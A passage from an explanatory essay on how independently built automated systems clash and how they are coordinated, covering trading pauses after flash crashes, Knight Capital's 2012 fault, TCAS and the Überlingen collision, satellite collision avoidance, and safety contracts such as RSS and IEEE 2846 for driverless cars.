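The five-second pause in Chicago appears to have worked, since the price turned at almost exactly that moment. This is plausible because buyers who act on what shares are worth are slower than programs that act on the last price, and a pause gives them time to arrive. In the simulation in *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018), prices rebound only if such buyers react to prices far from what the shares are worth. However, the label on the late SPY data appeared at nearly the same time as the pause, and Aldrich and colleagues allow that the pause may have been necessary for the recovery but not sufficient.

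Regulators soon introduced pauses for individual shares. Under the first version, in 2010, a 10% move within five minutes stopped trading in a large company's shares for five minutes on every US exchange. That would have caught Accenture long before one cent. It would have done nothing about the futures, which fell 5.1% in 13 minutes by Kirilenko and colleagues' measure. (Gensler gave the fall as 6.4%, which is their figure for the rebound.)

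A stricter system called limit up–limit down began to replace it in April 2013. Exchanges now may not execute trades outside a band around the average price of the last five minutes. For most large companies the band is 5% either way during most of the day, and if the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. Under this rule, with Accenture at $39.98, nobody could have sold it below about $38 at first. Stub quotes had already ended in December 2010, when market makers were first required to keep their quotes within a set distance of the best price, 8% for most large companies during the main part of the day.

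Like a price ceiling in a bookseller's program, these rules don't depend on anyone foreseeing which programs will clash. It is less certain that they also stop a fall from spreading, and the morning of 24 August 2015 suggests that they can interfere with each other. SEC staff counted 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds that day. Many exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares as SPY does, fell well below the value of what they held. An arbitrageur would normally have bought the fund and sold the shares, but that is risky when trading in some of the shares has stopped and nobody knows their price. Each pause was sensible for its own share, but the designers had given less thought to how several hundred pauses would affect traders who needed prices for everything at once.

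The bands also rely on a shared system to calculate and publish them. In June 2024, a fault in that system coincided with trades in Berkshire Hathaway's most expensive shares at about $185 each, down from more than $620,000. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled the trades.

A separate safeguard stops trading across the whole share market when the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day. It did so four times in March 2020. On 4 April 2025, after new US tariffs, the index closed 6% down without reaching the threshold. Neither episode is much evidence about flash crashes, because both followed real news that gave prices reason to stay down. Limits on shares also don't protect other markets, such as US government bonds, which had a flash event in October 2014.

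### Knight Capital, a fault in one firm

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, then one of the largest US share-trading firms, lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of unwanted trading. The cause was quite different from that of the flash crash, though people often mention the two together. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the cause step by step.

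Knight had a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July it installed new code on the program's eight servers, but a technician missed one of them and no second person checked. The missed server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code used a signal that had once switched Power Peg on.

Power Peg, an old order-splitting function, might have done little harm if it had still stopped when a customer's order was complete. It originally did this by counting the shares it had bought or sold, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and never retested Power Peg. So when the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server kept sending orders for customers whose orders had long been filled. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in the shares of 154 companies,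 an average of almost 19,000 trades per order.

Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". The emails weren't designed as alarms, and nobody acted on them.

Replacing the other agents with ordinary ones, as the rough test requires, would clearly not have prevented the failure. The other traders were already ordinary, and the eighth server would have flooded any market with orders. Knight's other seven servers handled the same kind of order correctly in the same market that morning. Knight falsely assumed that the old code was gone, but this assumption was about its own machines, and anyone at Knight could have checked it by looking.

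Knight's failure was much simpler to remedy. A second technician could have compared the eight servers, and the SEC notes that Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the program with those that entered it. Waddell & Reed could have checked its program just as thoroughly on 6 May and found no error, because the program was selling 9% of the volume as instructed.

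## Coordinating manoeuvres by message between aircraft, satellites and cars

Agents can try to avoid a clash by telling each other what they are about to do, whereas trading pauses and price limits contain a clash after it has started. Airliners have exchanged such messages since the 1990s. Satellite operators also exchange them, often by email, but competing fleets of driverless cars seem to have barely begun.

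### When both dodge the same way

Suppose two aircraft approach each other at the same height, and each can either climb or descend. They pass safely if one climbs and the other descends. If each picks a direction at random, they pick the same one half the time. If they notice and pick again, the chance that they clash on all *n* tries is (1/2)ⁿ, which is about 0.1% after ten tries. But if they have 35 seconds left and need ten seconds to fly each attempt and detect a clash, they have time for only three tries, and one pair in eight would still be on a collision course.

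Following identical fixed rules can be worse than choosing at random. Two aircraft that both follow the rule "climb" will clash every time, because up is the same direction for both. Keeping right works for two drivers who face each other because their right-hand sides are on opposite sides of the road.

A rule that the higher aircraft climbs is better, but it can fail when the two are nearly level. If each aircraft measures its own height to the foot but reports it in steps of 25 feet, one at 36,010 feet and one at 36,005 feet will both report 36,000. Each compares its own exact height with the other's reported height and calculates that it is the higher one, so both climb.

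Every aircraft has a unique number, and if two announce the same direction, the one with the higher number switches. A single exchange of messages is enough, whatever the two chose at first, provided that each aircraft receives the other's message and both then fly the resulting directions.

### How TCAS assigns directions

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) coordinates manoeuvres between aircraft by message. US airlines and authorities began looking for a collision avoidance system after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. The first designs, which did not require aircraft to cooperate, proved impractical. According to a TCAS booklet from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, one major obstacle was that the aircraft needed compatible manoeuvres, which require a reliable link between them. By the end of 1993, US rules required TCAS on airliners with more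 than 30 seats.

TCAS works independently of air traffic controllers, as a last resort if they fail to keep aircraft apart. An encounter at cruising height goes like this:

1. The TCAS unit sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their height. It works out the distance from the time each reply takes, then divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time left until the closest approach.
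2. At about 48 seconds, pilots hear "traffic, traffic" and look for the other aircraft.
3. At about 35 seconds, the unit selects a direction and pilots hear a *resolution advisory*, such as "climb, climb". They should respond within five seconds and climb or descend at 1,500 feet a minute.
4. Once a second, the unit sends its choice to the other aircraft as a restriction. If it has selected a climb, the message limits the other unit to downward advisories.

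Usually one aircraft's unit detects the threat slightly earlier and chooses a direction first, and the other aircraft's unit then chooses the opposite one. If both choose the same direction at once, the aircraft with the higher transponder address reverses its choice.

If both crews respond after five seconds, each aircraft moves roughly 700 feet vertically before the closest approach, which puts about 1,400 feet between them. If one crew stays level, the other's manoeuvre still gives around 700 feet. The scheme therefore still works if one crew ignores its advisory, but a crew that does the opposite of what its advisory says is much more dangerous.

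The FAA reports that safety studies estimate TCAS reduces near mid-air collisions by more than 90%. The studies also showed that TCAS would cause a few that would not otherwise happen. Its designers had to assume that other aircraft report their height accurately and don't manoeuvre in ways that defeat its advisories, and that pilots respond as expected.

Unlike the builders of Talos and Skynet, manufacturers of TCAS units follow one published standard, and newer versions of TCAS can coordinate with older ones. This removes most of the uncertainty about how two TCAS units will interact, but the standard does not bind everyone who can give a pilot instructions.

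### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on the two aircraft died. Both aircraft had working TCAS units of the same model. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's aircraft accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the last minute before the collision from the flight recorders and the memory of the Tupolev's TCAS unit.

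Both aircraft were cruising at about 36,000 feet on paths that crossed at a right angle. Two controllers in Zurich were responsible for that airspace, but only one was in the control room, handling two workstations while the other rested. Technicians had taken the main telephone lines and the on-screen warning of conflicts between aircraft out of service. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger two minutes before the collision, and staff there tried eleven times to telephone Zurich.

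| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Crew hears "traffic, traffic" | Crew hears "traffic, traffic" |
| 21:34:49 | Controller begins an instruction to descend quickly | No instruction from the controller |
| 21:34:56 | Crew starts to descend; TCAS advisory to climb | TCAS advisory to descend |
| 21:34:58 | Descent continues | Pilot switches off the autopilot and descends |
| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats the instruction | Descent continues |
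| 21:35:10 | Descent continues | TCAS advisory to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | Descent continues | Crew reports "TCAS descent"; controller misses it |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS advisory to climb faster | Descent continues |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The two TCAS units coordinated correctly. The Boeing was about 50 feet lower, so its unit selected a descent and the Tupolev's selected a climb. If both had selected the same direction, the Boeing's unit would have switched because it had the higher address. Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the advisories would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them.

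BFU found that the controller's instruction came too late to preserve the required distance, but would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not acted. His plan relied on the Boeing staying level, and TCAS had just instructed the Boeing's crew to descend. The crew followed that advisory, which depended on the Tupolev not descending and would have prevented the collision without the controller's instruction.

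The controller could not detect this in time because TCAS units did not send their advisories to his workstation. He depended on the pilots to report them by radio. The Boeing's report came 23 seconds after the advisory, partly because the copilot was away from his seat and the frequency was busy. By then the controller was answering another aircraft at the second workstation. He had also told the Tupolev's crew that the Boeing was to their right, when it was to their left.

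A copilot on the Tupolev, who had no assigned duties on that flight, pointed out that the TCAS advisory was to climb. The captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. BFU gives several possible reasons for his choice, including trust in controllers and limited familiarity with TCAS, without settling on one. The crew had studied TCAS theory but had not practised responding to advisories in a simulator.

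The crew's operations manual prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS advisory, but it also described controllers' instructions as the most important means of avoiding collisions, along with looking out of the window. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, which a pilot could take to mean that the controller had priority. International rules left the pilot free to use his best judgement. The BFU lists the crew's descent as an immediate cause of the accident and these contradictory rules as a systemic one, which seems fair.

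In the Überlingen collision, an automated scheme clashed with a human controller who could direct one of the aircraft without taking part in the scheme. It was not a clash between two independently built machines, because people flew both aircraft and the machines agreed. Driverless cars will meet similar outsiders, such as police officers directing traffic by hand.

### Changing the advice when someone disobeys

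Both aircraft carried TCAS version 7.0, which could have issued a *reversal* during the descent, swapping their advised directions. A reversal needs its own coordination, because if only one aircraft changed direction, both would go the same way. In the scheme the FAA describes, the unit with the lower address can start the reversal, and the other follows.

BFU sets out the conditions for a reversal in version 7.0:

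- The new directions must give more separation than the old ones, and at least 100 feet.
- The aircraft must already be more than 100 feet apart in height in the new direction.
- At least nine seconds must have passed since the first advisory.
- At least four seconds must remain before the closest approach.

The designers wanted to prevent frequent reversals because pilots would have lost trust in TCAS. The second condition works if one aircraft quickly moves well above or below the other. At Überlingen, both aircraft descended at similar speeds and stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically, so TCAS issued stronger versions of its original advice instead of reversing it. The Tupolev had started down first and was slightly lower by then, so when the Boeing's pilot obeyed and descended faster, he reduced the gap.

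Engineers knew about the weakness and had developed a modification before the accident. When EUROCONTROL's specialists simulated the encounter with the modification, TCAS produced a reversal, and the aircraft would have passed safely if the Boeing's crew had followed it. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012) lists the flaw as a contributory factor at Überlingen and in a 2001 accident near Yaizu in Japan, where two airliners narrowly missed each other. FlightGlobal reports that researchers found eight other such events in Europe over about five years. *Safety analysis of upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (2009) traces the old logic to "certain assumptions and engineering judgment" that engineers had to reconsider after experience in service.

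The standard for version 7.1, which has new reversal logic, was approved in June 2008, almost six years after the collision. *Separation Anxiety* (Rosenkrans, 2009) describes what happens when a crew descends despite an advisory to climb. Both crews immediately receive reversed advisories, so the crew that disobeyed is now advised to descend, as it is already doing, and the other crew switches from descending to climbing. The new logic still depends on the other crew promptly obeying an advisory opposite to the one it has just followed.

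Version 7.1 also replaced a message that pilots had misunderstood. "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" always meant that they should climb or descend more slowly, but the wording did not specify whether to increase or reduce the speed. The FAA reports that some pilots increased it and moved closer to the other aircraft. The new wording is "level off, level off".

Three months after the accident, BFU recommended that international rules require pilots to follow a TCAS advisory whatever a controller tells them, unless doing so would be too dangerous. This requirement is now standard, but a controller who hasn't heard about the advisory can still give a contradictory instruction. BFU therefore also recommended sending advisories to controllers automatically.

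### Satellites that move out of the way

Satellites have no common system like TCAS. Operators usually have hours or days of warning, but they know the satellites' future positions only roughly, so they work with probabilities. Many plan a manoeuvre when the chance of collision exceeds about 1 in 10,000. A small thruster burn is then enough, unless the other operator makes one that cancels it out.

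On 2 September 2019, the European Space Agency (ESA) raised the orbit of its wind-measuring satellite Aeolus to avoid one of SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites. The two operators had exchanged emails on 28 August, when the estimated risk of collision was about 1 in 50,000, and neither planned to move its satellite. The estimate later rose to roughly 1 in 600. SpaceX said that a fault in its paging system had kept its on-call staff from seeing the later messages. ESA moved its satellite without an agreement, which worked because the Starlink satellite held its course. If SpaceX had also moved its satellite, with neither side knowing the other's plan, the two manoeuvres could have cancelled each other out.

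In the second case, in spring 2021, a newly launched satellite belonging to OneWeb, a rival internet company, was climbing through the region where Starlink satellites orbit. US military tracking data indicated that it would pass within 60 metres of one of them in early April, with a reported collision probability of 1.3%. Starlink satellites have an automated system that can plan and carry out avoidance manoeuvres. OneWeb said that it could not coordinate with this system because it didn't know what the system would do next, and that SpaceX switched it off so that OneWeb could steer its satellite clear.

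SpaceX disputed much of this in a filing to the US communications regulator. It denied that there had been a near miss and said that the satellites would have passed safely even without a manoeuvre. It also said that OneWeb had asked it to suspend the automation temporarily, and that the two teams had coordinated well. The companies were competitors before the same regulator, and each had reason to present the event in its own favour. Collision risk estimates also change as new tracking data arrive, so a high early estimate and a low later one can both be made in good faith. The accounts agree that two capable operators decided it was safest for one satellite to move while the other's automation was off.

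NASA and SpaceX made a similar arrangement permanent in March 2021. They agreed that Starlink satellites would move out of the way of NASA's spacecraft and that NASA would generally not manoeuvre its own. Who operates each spacecraft determines which one moves, so the operators don't need to negotiate during an encounter. This is harder to extend to dozens of operators, because each pair has to agree who moves, and a satellite without thrusters can't be the one to do so.

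Case-by-case emails also became less practical as the number of satellites grew. SpaceX reported about 144,000 Starlink avoidance manoeuvres in the six months to the end of May 2025, or almost 800 a day. It publishes its satellites' predicted paths, including planned manoeuvres, so that other operators can check their own plans against them. This works best when all operators do the same. In December 2025, a SpaceX executive complained that a satellite from a Chinese launch had passed within about 200 metres of a Starlink satellite without prior coordination. The launch company, CAS Space, replied that the encounter happened almost 48 hours after the satellite separated from the rocket, when its own mission was over, but neither statement makes clear who should have sent a message.

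Another encounter in late 2025 shows why operators need to share planned manoeuvres as well as current positions. According to SpaceX, a Starlink satellite was due to pass about 9 kilometres from another operator's satellite. Five hours beforehand, the other satellite manoeuvred without its operator having shared the plan, which cut the expected distance to about 60 metres. SpaceX says it detected the change with Stargaze, a tracking system that uses the star-sensing cameras on its own satellites, and that the Starlink satellite responded within an hour. In January 2026 the company offered Stargaze's collision warnings to other operators free of charge. Tracking can detect a surprise manoeuvre only after it happens, so a manoeuvre 20 minutes before the encounter would have left far less time to respond.

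### What cars could tell each other

Fletcher and colleagues proposed that driverless cars broadcast their planned manoeuvres. A car would start with very cautious assumptions about every vehicle around it, then relax them for vehicles that had broadcast their plans. A missing message would delay the car but not make it less safe, because the car would stay cautious.

Fletcher and colleagues also named two obstacles, the first of which is partial adoption. If a share *p* of cars has the equipment, the chance that both cars in a random encounter have it is *p*². That is 1% when a tenth of cars are equipped and 25% when half are. Aviation avoided much of this problem because TCAS uses transponders that most aircraft already carried for air traffic control, so a TCAS unit can advise its own crew about an aircraft that has a transponder but no TCAS. Cars had no such device in common. However,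 a company that runs driverless cars can equip its whole fleet at once, and if three companies agreed on a message format, they would cover every encounter among their cars.

The second obstacle is wrong data. A false message is more dangerous than a missing one because it makes the receiving car less cautious. At Main Circuit, Skynet's software would have reported a blockage that did not exist, and no plan to move until Talos was already pulling out. Broadcasting Skynet's planned route might therefore have made Talos less cautious shortly before Skynet moved. A simpler message might have helped more, such as a notice that Skynet was in a recovery mode and could move off without warning.

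By 2026 the technical groundwork for cars to coordinate manoeuvres by message existed but was not in common use. The basic safety message, which US engineers standardised years ago, gives a car's position, speed and heading about ten times a second. It would have helped Talos detect a slow car, but it doesn't include the car's next manoeuvre. In 2023 the engineering body SAE International published a standard for vehicles to share and coordinate manoeuvres. That year, NHTSA withdrew a 2017 proposal to require new cars to carry equipment for communicating with each other, so US carmakers have no equivalent of the TCAS mandate.

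There is no public evidence that Waymo, Zoox and Tesla exchange manoeuvre messages on the road. Messages could have helped in the October standoff in Austin, but a tie-break by number alone might not have been enough. Either of two aircraft can usually climb or descend, but on a narrow street the rule might pick the one car that can't reverse because another is right behind it. The cars would first have to tell each other which of them had room to move, and the companies would have to agree on what counts as room.

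## Agreed safety rules and stated assumptions

Messages help only when both vehicles have compatible equipment and enough time to use it. Makers can also agree in advance on what each vehicle will do and what its design may assume about the others. Computer scientists write such agreements as *assume-guarantee contracts*, which state what a component is guaranteed to do if its surroundings behave as assumed.

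*Composing Specifications* (1993), by the computer scientists Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport, describes a circuit that gives the right output only if each input wire carries a 0 or a 1. If a wire carries a voltage halfway between, the designer guarantees nothing about the output. Assuming that others will behave a certain way also does not make them do so. A designer can assume that nobody presses two keys at once but cannot prevent it, just as a carmaker that assumes other cars never reverse does nothing to stop them from reversing.

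### When circular promises hold

Two cars may not behave as promised even if each promises exactly what the other assumes, because neither assumption has been shown to hold to begin with.

Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, show both outcomes with one pair of tiny programs. The first program controls a number *c* and keeps copying the current value of another number, *d*, into it. The second controls *d* and keeps copying *c* into it. Both numbers start at 0. The first program promises that *c* will always be 0, provided that *d* always is, and the second promises the reverse. Here the joint conclusion is true, and the proof goes forward through time:

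1. At the start both numbers are 0, so both promises hold.
2. Suppose both promises have held up to some step. Then both assumptions have held up to that step as well, so each program must keep its promise for one more step.
3. The same argument applies at the next step, and at every step after it. Neither program can be the first to break its promise.

The second step works only if the contract has the right form. "If *d* is always 0, then *c* is always 0" is too weak, because the first program can change *c* and still satisfy the contract if *d* changes later. Under the same rule, a driver who cut in at noon would not be at fault if the other driver ran a red light at one o'clock. Abadi and Lamport used this weaker form in 1993 and replaced it in 1995 with a requirement that the guarantee hold at least one step longer than the assumption.

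Suppose instead that the first program must *eventually* make *c* equal 1, provided that *d* eventually equals 1, and that the second must eventually make *d* equal 1, provided that *c* eventually does. The same two programs satisfy these contracts, since each would copy a 1 if the other's number ever became 1. But both numbers stay at 0 forever, so the joint conclusion that both eventually equal 1 is false. The proof fails because there is no first violation to rule out, since a number that is still 0 after a thousand steps might yet become 1. Abadi and Lamport call such failures "sins of omission that do not occur at any particular instant".

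A promise that something bad will never happen is a *safety property*, and a promise that something good will eventually happen is a *liveness property*. Abadi and Lamport's main theorem in 1993 allows the circular argument when all the components' assumptions are safety properties and some technical conditions hold. According to *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* (2000), proofs that use certain circular rules can be efficiently rewritten without those rules.

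For cars, "never hit another car" is a safety property and "eventually leave the junction" is a liveness property. Mutual guarantees can therefore rule out collisions and still allow deadlock. For example, if two cars are each guaranteed to move once the other has moved, both guarantees hold even if neither car ever moves.

Adding a deadline makes the requirement to back up a safety property, because a car then violates it at a definite moment. If a car must back up within 10 seconds of getting stuck, it violates the requirement when the tenth second ends, even if it is waiting for the other car. The makers would still need a tie-break to keep both cars from backing up and returning at the same time.

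### A safe distance between two cars

A program can leave a number at 0 at any time, but a car travelling at 15 metres per second can keep its promise not to hit the car in front only if it left enough room a few seconds earlier.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, calculate how much. They work at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, and they call their model *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS). It turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into mathematics, starting from five common-sense rules:

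- Don't hit the car in front.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
- Don't insist on your right of way.
- Take care where you can't see far.
- Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

For a car following another in the same direction, the smallest safe gap is:

d_min = [ v_r ρ + ½ a_max,accel ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_max,accel)² / (2 a_min,brake) − v_f² / (2 a_max,brake) ]₊

| Symbol | Meaning |
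|---|---|
| d_min | Smallest safe gap between the front of the rear car and the back of the front car |
| v_r, v_f | Speeds of the rear car and the front car |
| ρ | Response time of the rear car |
| a_max,accel | Hardest acceleration by the rear car during its response time |
| a_min,brake | Weakest braking by the rear car after its response time |
| a_max,brake | Hardest braking by the front car |
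| [ ]₊ | Replace a negative result with zero |

The formula covers the case where the front car brakes as hard as it ever will, while the rear car speeds up during its response time and then brakes only as hard as it has to. For example, take two cars travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s², rear braking of 4 m/s² and front braking of 8 m/s². During the response time the rear car covers 7.75 metres and reaches 16 metres per second, and it then needs another 32 metres to stop. The front car stops within 14.1 metres, so the rear car must start at least 25.7 metres behind.

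Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the situation dangerous once the gap drops below this distance. The rear car then has ρ seconds before it must brake at a_min,brake or harder, and it must keep doing so until the gap is safe again. If it stops first, it must stay stopped while the gap is unsafe. The front car must not brake harder than a_max,brake.

Their proof that the rear car never hits the front one resembles the argument about *c* and *d*. Two cars can't collide without first being too close. Whenever a safe gap becomes unsafe, it is at that moment exactly large enough for the prescribed response, so the rear car either restores a safe gap or stops without contact. The argument then starts again from the next safe moment.

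The full model adds a safe sideways distance, and a situation counts as dangerous only when two cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways. It also covers junctions, pedestrians and places where something blocks the view. The main result is that no collisions can occur if all road users follow the rules.

With many cars on the road, a car must also be able to follow all its safety rules at once. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues made each rule in RSS limit how a car may move relative to one other car, so that obeying the strictest limit satisfies all of them. They give an example of a seemingly harmless extra rule that would break this. If a car also had to speed up when another approached fast from behind, it could have to accelerate for the car behind and brake for the car in front at the same time.

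### Same formula, different numbers

Suppose one maker builds its cars to brake at up to 8 m/s², and a second maker assumes that no car in front will brake harder than 6 m/s². At 15 m/s, the second maker's car keeps a gap of 21.0 metres but needs 25.7. If the front car brakes fully and the rear car does only what its own contract requires, the rear car will hit the stopped car at about 6 m/s (22 km/h).

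Both makers could truthfully claim to follow RSS, yet their assumptions clash in a way that RSS is meant to prevent. The rear car assumes that the front car will brake no harder than a_max,brake, and the front car uses the same parameter to limit its own braking. The proof holds only if the front car's limit is no higher than the value the rear car assumes.

The mismatch could go unnoticed for years. In this example the rear car would stop in time if it braked at 4.7 m/s² instead of the promised 4, and most cars can brake harder than that on a dry road. The error could cause a collision if the front car braked hard and the rear car reacted slowly or braked weakly.

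Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that the rear car cannot know how hard the front car can brake. They argue that regulators should therefore set the braking values, with different ones for human drivers, robots and icy roads. I would add that under a limit as low as 6 m/s², a front car with better brakes could not brake fully for a child who runs into the road, at least while another car was too close behind.

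### What the no-collision result needs

The result holds only if all road users comply, including people who have never heard of RSS. It's best read as a check that the rules don't contradict one another. If cars that followed every rule could still collide, the rules would be defective. The result gives no estimate of how many collisions will happen on a real street, where some drivers speed and some pedestrians step out without looking.

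Even driverless cars would need to agree on more than braking. RSS measures distances along and across lanes, so two cars must agree on where the lanes are. In the 2007 race, Cornell's Skynet was working with a lane that was too narrow and MIT's Talos with one that was 3 metres too wide. The cars must also agree on who has priority. A car that is wrong about either can break the rules on the road while correctly applying them to its own map.

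Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues first prove their results about driving decisions for a car that perceives its surroundings accurately, and then deal with sensing errors. They list four kinds: missing an object, detecting one that isn't there, measuring an object wrongly, and mistaking its meaning, such as the colour of a traffic light. Their main protection is to have at least two independent systems capable of detecting each object. This helps as long as the systems don't fail in the same conditions.

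A car can brake for a ghost object (one it detects but that isn't there) without breaking the agreed rules, provided it brakes no harder than the agreed limit, which the car behind is designed to allow for. It can then stand in a junction indefinitely without breaking any of the distance rules. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) doesn't exclude this liveness failure, in which a car follows the rules but makes no progress.

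The rules must also apply in recovery modes, because that is when another maker's designers are least able to guess what will happen. The simplest version of RSS assumes that cars never drive backwards, but the full version covers cars moving towards each other and requires both to brake. A car may therefore reverse if it still keeps the required distances, but a recovery mode that shrinks those distances to get the car unstuck would break the rules.

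RSS appeared ten years after the MIT–Cornell collision, but its rules can still be applied to the two cars, and Talos fairly clearly fails them. With illustrative values of 0.5 seconds for response time and 1 m/s² for sideways acceleration and braking, two cars side by side, neither moving sideways, need 50 centimetres between them plus an allowance for drift. Talos's fixed margin for objects it classed as static was 30 centimetres, and its recovery timers could cut that to zero. Talos then turned across Skynet's front, and the second rule forbids cutting in like this.

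RSS also applies to stopped cars. With the earlier values, a stationary car needs 37.5 centimetres of clear road in front of it, because it might start moving during its response time. Talos's software did not account for this possibility in objects slower than 3 metres per second.

Skynet is harder to judge because it was moving forward through its turn while Talos cut in, so it may have complied with the basic rules until just before the collision. But RSS also requires a car to compensate for another vehicle's mistake when it can do so safely. Skynet did not brake, because its software had filtered Talos out and then lost track of it. If braking would have prevented the contact, Skynet also violated RSS.

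Installing RSS in both cars would not have been enough to prevent the collision. The rules would have received the same faulty inputs, including a phantom obstacle, a wrong lane and a car classed as static. MIT's engineers could have avoided relying on the classification by treating every object as a car that might move, but Talos would then have needed more room to pass each concrete barrier on the course.

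The duty to compensate also relies on a simplifying assumption. A car planning an evasive manoeuvre predicts that the other car will keep its current acceleration or, if it is slowing down, keep braking at the same rate until it stops. This is reasonable if the other driver isn't reacting. But if two cars use different values in the formula, each may conclude that the other has broken the rules, and both may swerve. The no-collision proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that every car follows the rules.

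### IEEE 2846

IEEE 2846, published in April 2022, comes closest of any standard to making carmakers state such assumptions. It applies to *safety-related models*, meaning RSS and any other representation of safe driving that relies on expectations about other road users.

The standard is organised by traffic situation. An overview by its working group, IEEE (2022), lists situations such as following another road user, driving beside one, meeting an oncoming one and crossing a junction with or without a clear view. For each, the standard specifies which properties of the other road user's motion a developer must put a limit on. When a car follows another, for instance, the developer must consider how hard the car in front might brake. If there is also a vehicle behind, the developer must also consider how fast that vehicle might accelerate, how weakly it might brake and how long it might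 take to respond.

The limits have to cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which IEEE 2846 defines as technically possible and "with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The overview gives the limits as symbols, without values. A developer must consider some maximum for the front car's braking, but the standard doesn't specify whether it should be 6 or 8 m/s². *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that the standard leaves further refinement to regulators or manufacturers.

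It makes sense to leave the numbers open, because braking that is foreseeable on a dry motorway may be impossible on ice, and traffic differs from city to city. But reasonable methods can give very different values. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) applied the standard's method to nearly three hours of drone recordings from a university campus in Aachen, taking the most extreme behaviour observed as the limit. Among 328 cases of a car following another vehicle, the hardest braking by the vehicle in front was about 2.0 m/s². By contrast, a German regulation quoted in the 2022 overview lets an automated car assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s².

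With the German limit and the other values as before, the safe gap at 15 metres per second is 28.5 metres. With a limit of 2.0, the RSS formula gives zero, but it doesn't apply because its proof requires the front car's limit to be higher than the rear car's guaranteed braking. Calculating directly from the cars' motion gives about 1.5 metres. Certad and colleagues don't recommend driving that close. Their figure comes from how hard people braked during three hours on a quiet campus, which is far too short a time to capture a rare emergency stop.

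Writing the assumptions down would still have helped in 2007. Once Talos pulled in front of Skynet, Skynet became the vehicle behind, and MIT's team would have had to state how fast Skynet might accelerate. Talos's software in effect assumed zero acceleration for a slow or stationary object, which looks wrong once written down. Written assumptions would not have prevented other clashes. Cornell's rule that a vehicle outside the lane did not matter isn't a limit on anyone's motion, and difficulty detecting slow movement is a perception error, which IEEE 2846 excludes.

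In the 2022 overview, the working group called IEEE 2846 the only standard to provide "a framework for acceptable risk". According to the official scope on IEEE's working group page, however, the standard does not guarantee the safety of the overall system in all scenarios. Li, Fiaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems*, add that it does not guarantee that two conforming vehicles are safe with each other. The example with limits of 6 and 8 m/s² shows why, since both makers would have considered the required property.

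IEEE lists the 2022 standard as active. Its first amendment, 2846a-2025, has been completed, though the working group's page lists it as pending publication. The group has also published a recommended practice, IEEE 3321-2024. According to IEEE (2024), it offers ways to find suitable values for the assumptions, update them as a traffic situation develops, and check them. This guidance may make different makers' values more similar, but two makers with different data can follow it and still choose different values.

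Outsiders can't easily tell how much companies used the standard in 2025 and 2026. The public examples are mostly research, such as the Aachen study. Waymo, Zoox and Tesla don't appear to have published the assumed limits their cars use, so outsiders can't compare them. A comparison would need only a short list of numbers from each company, not source code.

### Does caution block the road?

The obvious way to avoid a clash over braking is to assume the worst. The cost is space, and a lane with longer gaps carries fewer cars. With cars 4.5 metres long travelling at 15 metres per second, and the other values unchanged, the formula gives:

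| Hardest braking expected of the front car | Gap | Cars per hour in one lane |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 21.0 m | 2,120 |
| 8 m/s² | 25.7 m | 1,790 |
| 10 m/s² | 28.5 m | 1,640 |
| No limit | 39.8 m | 1,220 |

In the last row, the rear car assumes the front car could stop instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this assumption as incompatible with normal traffic. They also reject a rule that a car may change lanes only if nobody else has to adjust, because in dense traffic it might never change lanes. They argue that an overly defensive car both delays and confuses human drivers. Longer gaps would also invite other drivers to cut in, and the cautious car would then have to drop back again.

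Their reply is to choose moderate limits and have a regulator set them. Some evidence suggests this needn't make cars drive too cautiously. Certad and colleagues cite a study that tried different RSS settings in a driving simulator and found that assertive driving could be the most useful while staying within the safety limits. How well that result applies to real streets depends on how accurately the simulator reproduces other drivers.

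A maker can also assume harder braking by the car in front without lengthening the following distance, if its own car brakes harder too. If the rear car is guaranteed to brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, its maker can assume that the front car brakes at 8 and still set a following distance of 15.0 metres. That is shorter than the distance for the car with the risky assumption and weaker brakes, and a lane of cars with the stronger brakes would carry about 2,770 an hour. Passengers would experience some sharp stops, and the guarantee would have to hold on worn tyres and wet roads.

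This works for following distances because a car's braking can be improved without changing other cars. It helps less in a narrow street, where the other car has to make room. Li and colleagues object that contracts such as RSS commit everyone in advance to one way of resolving conflicts, and that they fit poorly with agents already on the road, especially human drivers.

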